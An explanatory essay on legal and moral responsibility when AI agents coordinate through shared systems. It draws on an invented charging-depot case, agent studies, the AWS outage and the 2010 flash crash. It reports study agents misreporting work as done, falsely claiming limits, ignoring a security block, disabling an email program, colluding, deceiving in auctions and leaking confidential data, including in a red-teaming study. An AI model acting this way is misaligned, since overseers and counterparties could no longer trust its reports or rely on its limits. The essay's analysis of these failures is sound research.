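# Responsibility for harm caused by shared coordination systems among AI agents

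## AI agents, coordination layers and what it means to answer for harm

Companies increasingly give routine work to AI agents, software systems that plan a task, carry it out through other software and adjust to the results. Agents from different companies deal with one another through something they share, such as a booking system, a marketplace or a common message format. Harm can arise from that shared system even when every agent does what its makers intended. It is then unclear who must explain the harm, who must pay for it and who must stop it from happening again.

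In an invented case, the depot example, ten delivery companies charge their electric vans at the same depot. Each company's AI agent books charging through a shared coordination layer run by a separate firm. The layer's rules allow each agent to draw up to 100 kilowatts (kW). One afternoon electricity becomes cheap, and the layer sends all ten agents the same cheap-power signal. Each agent books 100 kW, and the layer accepts all ten bookings because its specification sets no cap on the total. Together the agents draw 1,000 kW from a line that can carry only 800 kW. The line's safety breaker cuts the supply, and a clinic on the same line loses $90,000 worth of refrigerated medicine.

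No component malfunctioned. The agents stayed within their limits, the coordination layer followed its specification, and the breaker worked as intended.

### Agents and the things they share

Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an AI agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome, then repeats the cycle. A language model does the planning, and the software around it turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. A depot agent, for example, might read the vans' battery levels, ask for a charging slot, find it taken and ask for a later one.

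A coordination layer is the shared system or set of rules through which agents exchange messages, receive tasks, trade or avoid conflicts. Reid and colleagues use a broader word, substrate, for any medium that lets one agent affect another, even a shared file system. They insist that governance has to cover both the medium and the agents on it. The depot case supports this, because inspecting each of the ten agents separately would have found nothing wrong. Coordination layers come in at least four kinds.

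The depot's booking layer is a form of traffic control, giving out access to something limited so that agents do not get in each other's way. Reid and colleagues draw the comparison with air traffic control, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national control systems but stays routine because an international framework spans both. Software can also control message traffic between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes a program named agentgateway, which sits between agent systems and the infrastructure they run on and manages routing and policy. The foundation is an industry body, under the non-profit Linux Foundation, that looks after open standards and tools for agents.

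In a marketplace, agents compete on terms the operator sets. Large retailers already run pricing agents that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices on Amazon's marketplace and to Amazon's own ranking algorithm. Tesla's Autobidder similarly bids in the electricity market on behalf of a large battery in South Australia.

In an orchestration framework, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. Each transfer of a task, data or authority is called a handoff. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) illustrates the coordination layer with a bank's loan applications. A planning unit breaks each application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening. A policy unit attaches the lending rules, a control unit runs the tasks and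 recovers from errors, and other components track progress and check the results. The paper, written by three employees of the software vendor Skan AI, describes a design for a system that works as intended. The agents under an orchestrator need not all belong to one company. Microsoft updated its Agent Framework in April 2026 so that developers can call agents from any vendor that supports a common protocol and can open their own agents to outside calls (Microsoft, 2026).

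That protocol is an example of the fourth and thinnest kind of layer, a written set of message rules that anyone may implement. Two such protocols are in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began at the AI company Anthropic, and in December 2025 the project announced that Anthropic was donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026 its maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the version they released that month, each request is self-contained and carries the protocol version, the identity of the software making the request and a list of what that software can handle. If an application needs to remember anything between requests, its developers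 must arrange that themselves. A booking system could therefore follow the specification fully without tracking how much power it had already committed.

With A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and delegate a task without a person arranging the exchange. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures so that agents can check whose card they are reading. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The protocol covers only the exchange between agents, and not what the receiving agent does inside its own process, according to a walk-through of a single delegation on the Agentic AI Foundation's site.

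Download figures alone don't establish how much coordination already happens across companies. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A and lists live uses in supply chains, finance and mobile phones, where Huawei's assistant Celia passes long tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues spoke to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that companies rarely set out to make agents coordinate. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs under strict limits. Both accounts can be right, since the foundation is promoting its own standard and the consultations reached only a selection of firms. The depot example is probably more advanced than what most companies run today, but the products to build it are on sale.

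### The parties

Discussions of liability for AI usually name three parties besides the victim: a developer who builds the system, a deployer who puts it to work and a user who directs it. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, objects that this assumes a human authorised a particular system to act. When one agent picks others from different companies during a task, no human chose the combination. In the depot example, the three roles also leave out the firm that runs the booking layer. It did not build, deploy or direct any of the ten agents, but its layer sent the signal. A fuller list has six parties.

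| Party | What it does | In the depot example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds an agent or the model inside it | The software firms behind the ten agents |
| Deployer | Puts an agent to work | The ten delivery companies |
| User | Gives an agent its day-to-day instructions | A dispatcher who wants the vans ready by evening |
| Layer operator | Runs the coordination layer and can change or stop it | The firm that runs the booking layer |
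| Protocol steward | Writes or maintains a protocol without running the systems that use it | The body behind the message standard, if the agents book through an open one |
| Victim | Suffers the loss | The clinic |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A delivery company that writes its own agent is both developer and deployer, and it often buys the underlying model from another company, which is then a second developer.

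Operators and stewards have different powers. The operator of the booking layer could have refused the ninth booking that afternoon. A steward can only publish a better version of the rules and wait for others to adopt it, which may take a long time. For example, the Model Context Protocol maintainers now keep a feature for at least twelve months after marking it for retirement.

### Who is able to act

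Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The tier determines who could have prevented an accident or could stop one in progress.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and controls the medium between them. Suppose a logistics company owned all the vans, all ten agents and the booking layer. It could cap the total, stagger the charging or switch an agent off without anyone's permission. Even if the company rented its AI model from a vendor, Reid and colleagues would still treat this as one organisation's system.

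The depot as described falls under federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules. The participants may have written the rules together, or a mediating party may have set them. Each delivery company can restrain only its own agent. Reid and colleagues, whose examples include capacity on a transmission line, argue that a company whose agents hold back from a shared resource soon loses out to companies whose agents do not. Limits therefore have to come from the shared framework, as quotas, prices or automatic cut-offs, which suggests that in the depot the layer operator should impose them. But an operator gets its powers from an agreement, and if its contracts guarantee every company 100 kW at any hour, it may need the companies' consent before imposing a cap.

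An open environment has no common authority. Without a booking layer, the ten agents would each read a public price feed and charge wherever their vans happened to be. A company could still limit what its own agent may do, refuse to deal with unknown agents, or join others in adopting voluntary standards. But nobody could compel the rest to follow, and nobody could see all ten power draws and reduce them.

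A company's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are. A company can also change tier without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to deal with a customer-service agent designed for humans.

These tiers help identify who *could* have installed a cap. Reid and colleagues deliberately leave the legal questions to others. Being able to prevent a loss does not by itself create a duty to pay for it.

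### Four senses of "responsible"

If the clinic's manager asks who is responsible for the spoiled medicine, she may be asking who caused the loss. Ten agents drew power, the layer sent them all the same signal, and whoever wrote the layer's specification left out a cap. Reid and colleagues call such cases "diffuse causation", in which no single step is decisive because the harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Better records would not identify a single culprit. On Reid and colleagues' account, one can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together.

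She may instead want to know who deserves blame. That depends on whether somebody ought to have acted differently, and on what they knew. An engineer who had seen the line's rating and still left out the cap is more to blame than one who could not have known it. The agents are poor candidates for blame because dismissal and lawsuits do not deter software, so it has to fall on people and organisations, or on nobody.

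Owing compensation is also different from being to blame. A court or a contract can make a blameless party pay, for instance because it profits from the activity or can insure against the loss more cheaply than a clinic can. Somebody may also deserve blame for a careless decision that caused no loss.

The last sense of responsibility is owing an explanation and a repair. Somebody has to establish what happened, tell the clinic, and change the system before the next afternoon when power is cheap. The layer operator is the natural candidate, even if it turns out to owe the clinic no money, because it saw all ten bookings and can propose the cap. Reid and colleagues hold that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on it. That is sensible but not enough for the depot, because each of the ten companies could give a complete and accurate account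 of its own 100 kW while nobody accounted for the combined 1,000 kW.

### The basic legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for one's actions. Gabison and Xian (2025) describe the main ways of assigning it under United States law in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The clinic would have to show, for example, that a careful operator would have looked up the capacity of the line before offering 1,000 kW of charging on it.

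Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. In the United States it usually governs defective products. Scholars disagree about whether it should govern AI agents, because software has features of both a product and a service, and courts usually apply negligence to harm from services. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Other scholars they cite prefer strict liability because agents are opaque and users are poorly placed to spot or fix a defect. For the clinic, the choice may matter less than it seems. A layer that did exactly what its specification required can be defective only in its design (or perhaps in its warnings). Courts often judge a design by asking whether a better alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

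Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for harm caused by someone who acts for you, such as an employee who injures somebody in the course of the job. It is distinct from a principal's own negligence in choosing or supervising an agent. It depends on control, so it does not normally apply to hiring an independent contractor. The doctrine is hard to apply to software because legal agency requires the consent of both sides and a program cannot consent. It would be of little use to the clinic in any case, because it requires a wrongful act by the employee, and it is hard to identify one that any of the ten agents committed.

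Joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who must then try to recover the others' shares. If a court held the operator and all ten companies jointly and severally liable, the clinic could collect its $90,000 from any of them that could pay, and the risk that one of them was bankrupt would fall on the others. Srinivasan lists this rule among those that legislators could choose for agents from several companies, along with liability in proportion to fault and a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent. The rule applies only to parties that a court has found liable, so the clinic would first have to establish their liability.

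## How a coordination layer does harm while every agent works as designed

Engineers saw systems do harm while every part worked as designed long before anyone built AI agents. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When a sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer followed this rule. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

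Every part worked as designed. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls this a system accident, a term she takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, and distinguishes it from accidents in which a component fails. Better components would not have helped, because the plant lacked a constraint on how its parts worked together, one requiring cooling water to be flowing before any catalyst went in. In Leveson's model, accidents happen when such constraints are missing or nobody enforces them.

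Her model also separates reliability from safety. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but cannot judge its safety without knowing the plant around it. Similarly, an agent that never exceeds its 100 kW limit is reliable, but its safety depends on the line and the other agents using it. Ten such agents can safely share a line that carries 2,000 kW, but their combined draw of up to 1,000 kW could overload a line that carries only 800 kW.

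According to Leveson, any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. The depot's booking layer could observe all bookings and act by refusing them. But its only goal was to fill requests of up to 100 kW each, and its model of the depot left out the power line. The result was an interaction failure, which is harm that comes from how parts work together even though each part meets its own specification. Because of such failures, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, concludes that checks on components cannot replace a check on the whole.

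Constraints can go missing in many ways. Five of them matter most for AI agents that share a layer.

### Many agents react alike to one signal

The depot's overload happened because the layer sent every agent the same cheap-power signal, then checked each booking only against the limit for a single agent. A cap on the total across agents or a rule that staggered start times would have prevented it. Agents with the same goal and information tend to make the same choice, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders reacted to the same falling share prices within minutes.

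*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI agents manage a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running the same language model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, with no quota. The agents then see one another's catches and can discuss them. After that, the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents together take 50 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so each agent can take ten tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over a simulated year. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

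The researchers tested 15 models on this scenario and on two mathematically equivalent ones, a shared pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53% of its runs. Four weaker models exhausted it in the first month of every run, so their agents averaged 20 tons each instead of a possible 120.

GovSim shows an interaction failure mixed with poor reasoning. Every catch was allowed, and the harm came from the total. Even a selfish agent would have fished less if it had thought a few months ahead, and Piatti and colleagues blame the collapses mainly on the models' inability to do so. Survival improved markedly when they added a sentence to the agents' instructions that, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), gave the sustainable amount and warned that the resource would shrink if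 everyone took more. Current models plan much further ahead than GPT-4o, so the percentages probably overstate the problem today. At the depot, though, foresight would not have been enough if no agent could see the other nine bookings.

### Two controllers give conflicting instructions

Suppose the power company also has a controller at the depot that can stop vans charging when the line nears its limit. The booking layer tells the agents to charge now because power is cheap. A minute later, the power company's controller tells them to stop. If each agent obeys the latest instruction, all ten stop, the load falls, the booking layer repeats its instruction and all ten start again. By morning the vans may still be half empty, although the booking layer, the controller and all ten agents followed their rules. The depot needs a rule about which system's instruction takes priority. Conflicting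 instructions also preceded the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, when an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system told it to climb.

AI agents have produced similar conflicts in the laboratory. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own isolated computer, with private documents and passwords, and could reach the others only through a message system. The team, mostly from the software company Salesforce, used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In one task, a security agent found that a software package was malicious and flagged it "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

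The message system worked, but it gave a "BLOCK" message no more force than any other text. Shekkizhar and colleagues fairly class the case as a failure of conduct by the release agent, which received the warning and ignored it. They also say the layer contributed, because it gave the security agent's objection no authority. A layer that refused to release a package while an objection stood would have prevented the harm, whatever the release agent did.

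### Two automated processes race each other

A race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, took down a large part of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in October 2025. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents, but AWS published an unusually precise account of how they interacted.

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Other systems find the database by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should answer to that name. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the following sequence for the night of 19 October:

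1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan already in use, which it was.
2. That Enactor then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newest plans, applied it everywhere within a short time and started a clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check from the first step was by now out of date.
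5. The clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age. But this plan was now the one in use, so every machine address for the database in that region disappeared.
6. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

Both Enactors had valid plans and carried out their steps in the prescribed order. Either a second check at the moment of writing or a ban on deleting the plan in use would have prevented the failure. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them on again.

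Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen, partly because the recovery set off a mass reaction to one signal. A separate program manages the physical servers that Amazon rents out, and it uses DynamoDB to renew a short lease on each one every few minutes. During the outage the leases ran out. When the database came back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts expired before they could finish and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and every server had a lease again about three hours after the database came back.

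A single company owned every program in this chain, so its engineers could stop all of them. A depot with ten companies' agents could have the same kind of race condition if an agent checked that a charging slot was free, was delayed, and then acted on the old answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly saw some AI agents act on approvals that had already lapsed. Agents leading a task routinely submitted the final result before the agents they had consulted replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

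### One field has two meanings at a handoff

An agent at the depot might report a battery level of "80", meaning the van is 80% full. If the layer interprets the number as 80 kilowatt-hours still to be charged, it will send power to a van that hardly needs it and leave an empty one waiting. The message arrives intact and passes every format check. Including the unit in the field definition would prevent the error, as would having the layer restate the request in its own terms for the agent to confirm.

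An American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after a confusion of this kind. The crew had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. The paper chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, however, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The chart and the database were each usable on their own. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the crew's request led to that keystroke. They include haste in the cockpit, poor training, a computer display that did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, a supplier that did not tell airlines about the mismatch, and the lack of a world standard for navigation databases. Each of the seven is logically complete, so an investigator who stops at "pilot error" has chosen one explanation over the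 others.

The AWS outage included a smaller example. An automatic system tests the machines that distribute internet traffic and removes any that fail. That night, it started using new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so tests failed even though the machines being tested were healthy. Because the system treated a test that did not get through as a machine failure, it repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back, until engineers switched off the part of the automation that was removing whole groups of them.

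Two AI agents can agree on a handoff in conversation and still record different things. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that nothing in the protocol reconciled what two agents believed or filed. In a simulated security incident, one report named the compromised machine correctly in its text but listed a decoy in the field that counted. The pairs that succeeded tended to read their terms back to each other line by line before filing, but the protocol did not require this.

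### An error is accepted and passed on

Suppose one depot agent misreads a maintenance notice and reports that the line can now carry 1,200 kW. The layer stores the number and supplies it to the other nine agents, which plan around it. Unlike the other patterns, this one starts with an ordinary mistake by one agent, which the layer then passes on to the other companies. Checking the number against the power company's own records would have stopped the mistake from spreading.

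Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. The rest of the team accepted the report and stopped trying. Another agent wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" about text that a teammate had quoted, without opening any of the four sources. Verification happened only where the set-up forced it, for instance through an automatic comparison that rejected results outside a set tolerance. The researchers caution that their evidence, much of it labelled by software, shows which failures occur but not how often. Still, the absence of any spontaneous check in such a large collection of runs is strong evidence that a layer operator should not rely on agents to catch one another's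 errors.

The problem can arise even when agents have no rival interests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of cooperating agents in which later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. The problem also occurs outside AI. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account database if lookups failed. During the outage, the lookups returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers.

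### The same agents under different market rules

Researchers can find out how much a layer contributes to an outcome by changing the layer and keeping the agents the same. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, did this at Microsoft with a simulated market. In its larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents representing invented Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and live music. An order that met every requirement scored a fixed value minus the price, and an order that missed one scored a loss of the full price. The researchers added up these scores to measure how well the market served its customers.

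When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred lowered the customers' total by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

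Speed mattered even more. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or cutting its prices, and customers would be worse off.

The agents were partly to blame because they took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. But the market also delivered each offer as soon as it arrived. The stronger models showed almost no preference for the first place in a list of search results, so a market that held all offers until a deadline and displayed them together might remove much of the advantage of arriving first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from longer lists came from the agents' limitations combined with the researchers' own design choices.

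The models in that experiment are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently. Shekkizhar and colleagues provide more recent evidence that market rules matter. They ran sealed-bid auctions in which some agents tried to deceive. The auction awarded the item to the highest authorised bid, so the deceivers lost to honest agents that bid their full value, and nobody had to detect the deception.

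### When an agent is simply wrong

Many failures in groups of agents have causes other than the agents' interaction. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known catalogue of multi-agent failures, covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven orchestration frameworks. Six human experts helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then used the list to classify failures in the recordings. About 44% of the failures were in system design, 32% were miscoordination between agents (the paper calls it "inter-agent misalignment") and 24% were poor checking of the result.

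The catalogue shows that better models alone would not address every failure, because some come from the roles, handoffs and final checks that a framework's designers chose. It does not measure how often correctly working agents cause harm together. The 44% figure is also not the layer's share of the blame, because the system design category includes agents that disobey their task or repeat a finished step, which a single agent can do on its own. The miscoordination category includes agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning. The agents in each run also shared a single task, and the models are now old.

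*Agents of Chaos* (2026) resembles the depot case even less. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat service and almost unrestricted control of their own computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One agent, asked to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program, but the information was still there afterwards. Other agents obeyed strangers or reported jobs as done when they were not. These are errors by individual agents or by the people who gave them so much access. Only a few of the eleven cases depended on agents being connected, such as those in which unsafe habits spread from one agent to another.

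A successful joint result can also hide an individual error. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated disputes, a vendor's agent and a client's agent filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had disclosed the vendor's confidential details about the cause of the fault.

### Did the layer malfunction?

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that harm ever occurs while everything works. They might say that a booking system that overloads a power line is a bad booking system, and that saying every part worked understates its operator's responsibility. Whether the critic is right depends on whether the layer met its own specification.

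Sometimes a layer breaks its specification. If the depot's rules had included a cap of 800 kW and a bug had let the ninth booking through, the accident would have been an ordinary component failure. The AWS outage comes close to this. AWS calls the race a "latent defect", and a system meant to replace old plans with new ones did the reverse. But each Enactor carried out its programmed steps, and testing one alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The outage can therefore be described as a failure of the whole address system or as a bad interaction between its parts. The choice of description made little practical difference for AWS, which was responsible for both the parts and the whole, but it matters a great deal when the parts belong to ten companies.

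The depot's actual layer followed its specification, but the specification was inadequate. The same was true of the English reactor, whose computer froze the controls as its programmers intended. A court might call this a design defect, but calling it a "malfunction" changes the word's meaning from departing from a specification to contributing to harm. In that second sense, every accident involves a malfunction by definition, so the word no longer helps identify who should have acted differently. Leveson similarly objects to accident diagrams that contain a box marked "Software Fails", arguing that software is a design and that it is unclear what it would mean for a design to fail. It is more useful to ask which constraint was missing and who knew enough to write it. At the depot, the power company knew the line's rating and the layer operator knew the bookings, but the accident could have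 happened without either of them knowing both.

The critic's case is weakest where a layer's rules are sound in themselves but unsafe with the participants that actually use it. Suppose the depot had run for two years without a cap, and the total never passed 600 kW because the ten companies' vans came back at different hours. Then all ten companies adopted agents that waited for the same cheap-power signal. The rules had not changed, and they had been adequate for the users they were written for.

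Experiments have isolated this effect. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a shared routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The rules of the resource stayed the same, but the resource survived the year in only 33% of runs, down from 53%. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, some models almost always colluded when prompts encouraged buyers to do so, while others consistently refused. An operator who had tested the market only with the models that refused would have had good reason to think it safe.

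Designers can guard against such accidents even if the participants change after the rules are written. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and that nobody should build such systems where the consequences would be catastrophic. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this is too pessimistic. Perrow considered mainly one remedy, adding back-up parts, which does make a system more complex. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen the connections within it, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. And they can limit an accident's effects without foreseeing every cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink. A cap tied to the line's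 rating is one such precaution, and would have protected the clinic whichever agents took part, even if nobody had predicted that they would all respond to the same signal.

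## Flash crashes: what traders, exchanges and regulators answered for

Rival firms' programs were trading through shared systems long before AI agents appeared, so financial markets have an unusually full record of who paid when something went wrong. An exchange is a layer operator, like the firm that runs the depot's booking layer. It takes orders from competing firms, matches buyers with sellers under published rules and can halt trading.

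### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 600 points in five minutes. That left it nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, down on the day. Twenty minutes later it had regained most of those 600 points.

The main account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released in final form in September 2010. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, wrote it together. The report traces the start of the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

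Share prices had been slipping all day on news of Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The sale took about twenty minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had sold as many contracts in a single day, but over more than five hours, using a mix of human traders and programs that did consider price and time.

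High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs that hold a position for seconds or minutes and try to end the day with no position. They soon began to sell what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders bought and sold contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

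At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, says the pause gave participants time to enter, change and cancel orders.

Stock exchanges did not pause trading together, and the worst moments in the stock market came after futures prices had started to recover. Many firms' trading programs had stopped because price moves exceeded the firms' own safety limits. Orders to trade at the best available price were then filled against stub quotes, which firms posted at absurd prices only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent, and some shares in other companies sold for $100,000 each. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

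### Why more trading meant faster selling

The selling program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. Each minute, it tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. This is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. But when fast traders pass the same contract among themselves ten times, volume rises by ten without any increase in the number of people who want to keep it.

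A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let B be the volume that has nothing to do with the program, s the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, and m the number of times each of those contracts trades within that minute, counting the first sale. Total volume is then B + ms. If the program sells 9% of that total in the next minute, its rate settles where s = 0.09(B + ms), or

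s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m).

With B at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each of its contracts trades once, about 1,640 if each trades five times and 9,000 if each trades ten times. Once m exceeds about 11, the rate keeps rising until the program runs out of contracts. The real market was more complicated, and nobody has shown that m stayed so high for whole minutes, but the formula shows that the program's speed depended on what other firms did with its contracts. Amazon's engineers could not control the same kind of feedback in 2025, when failed attempts to renew leases added to the queue of work.

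### Rival explanations

The regulators gave the large seller the main role in the crash. Its program had no price limit and sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so, more than half the order, afterwards, while the price was rising. The order therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers at the time. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was "sloppy order execution", which is probably a fair description of the seller's part.

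Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used the exchange's records to sort more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups. They concluded that fast traders had not started the fall in prices but appeared to have made it worse. A later version of the study, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues and also titled *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

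Both findings can be true. A program that always sells its holdings within seconds helps an ordinary market, where somebody is usually waiting to buy, but adds to the selling pressure when there are no buyers. The firms could truthfully report that their software did the same thing on 6 May as on 5 May, just as each depot agent could show that it had kept to its 100 kW.

Another possible cause is the way the markets were connected. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and in 2010 each exchange had its own rules for slowing trading. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders could move to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. If this explanation is right, any large order might have set off the crash on such a nervous day. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

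That is the most persuasive reading of the evidence, but it creates a problem for anyone seeking compensation. The crash depended on what the seller, the fast traders and the exchanges each did, so each could point out that its own part would have been harmless without the others.

### What Sarao's conviction settled

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand.

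The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes Sarao's main technique. A program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that hardly anybody could buy from them. Other firms' programs detected the heavy supply in the list of waiting orders and sold, and Sarao could then buy at the lower price.

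On 6 May 2010 he ran this program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. By the end its orders totaled 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the buy orders then visible. He also manually placed 135 other large sell orders, the last at about 2:45, and cancelled nearly all of them.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The plea summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* covers thousands of deceptive orders over about five years and gains of at least $12.8 million, but not the crash. In the CFTC's parallel civil case, Sarao admitted that his actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance" on the day of the crash. The court cited the regulators' earlier finding that such an imbalance had contributed to the disappearance of buyers, which had contributed to the fall. His admission therefore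 connects him to the crash only indirectly, and no trial tested any of these causal claims. The settlement barred him from publicly denying the findings.

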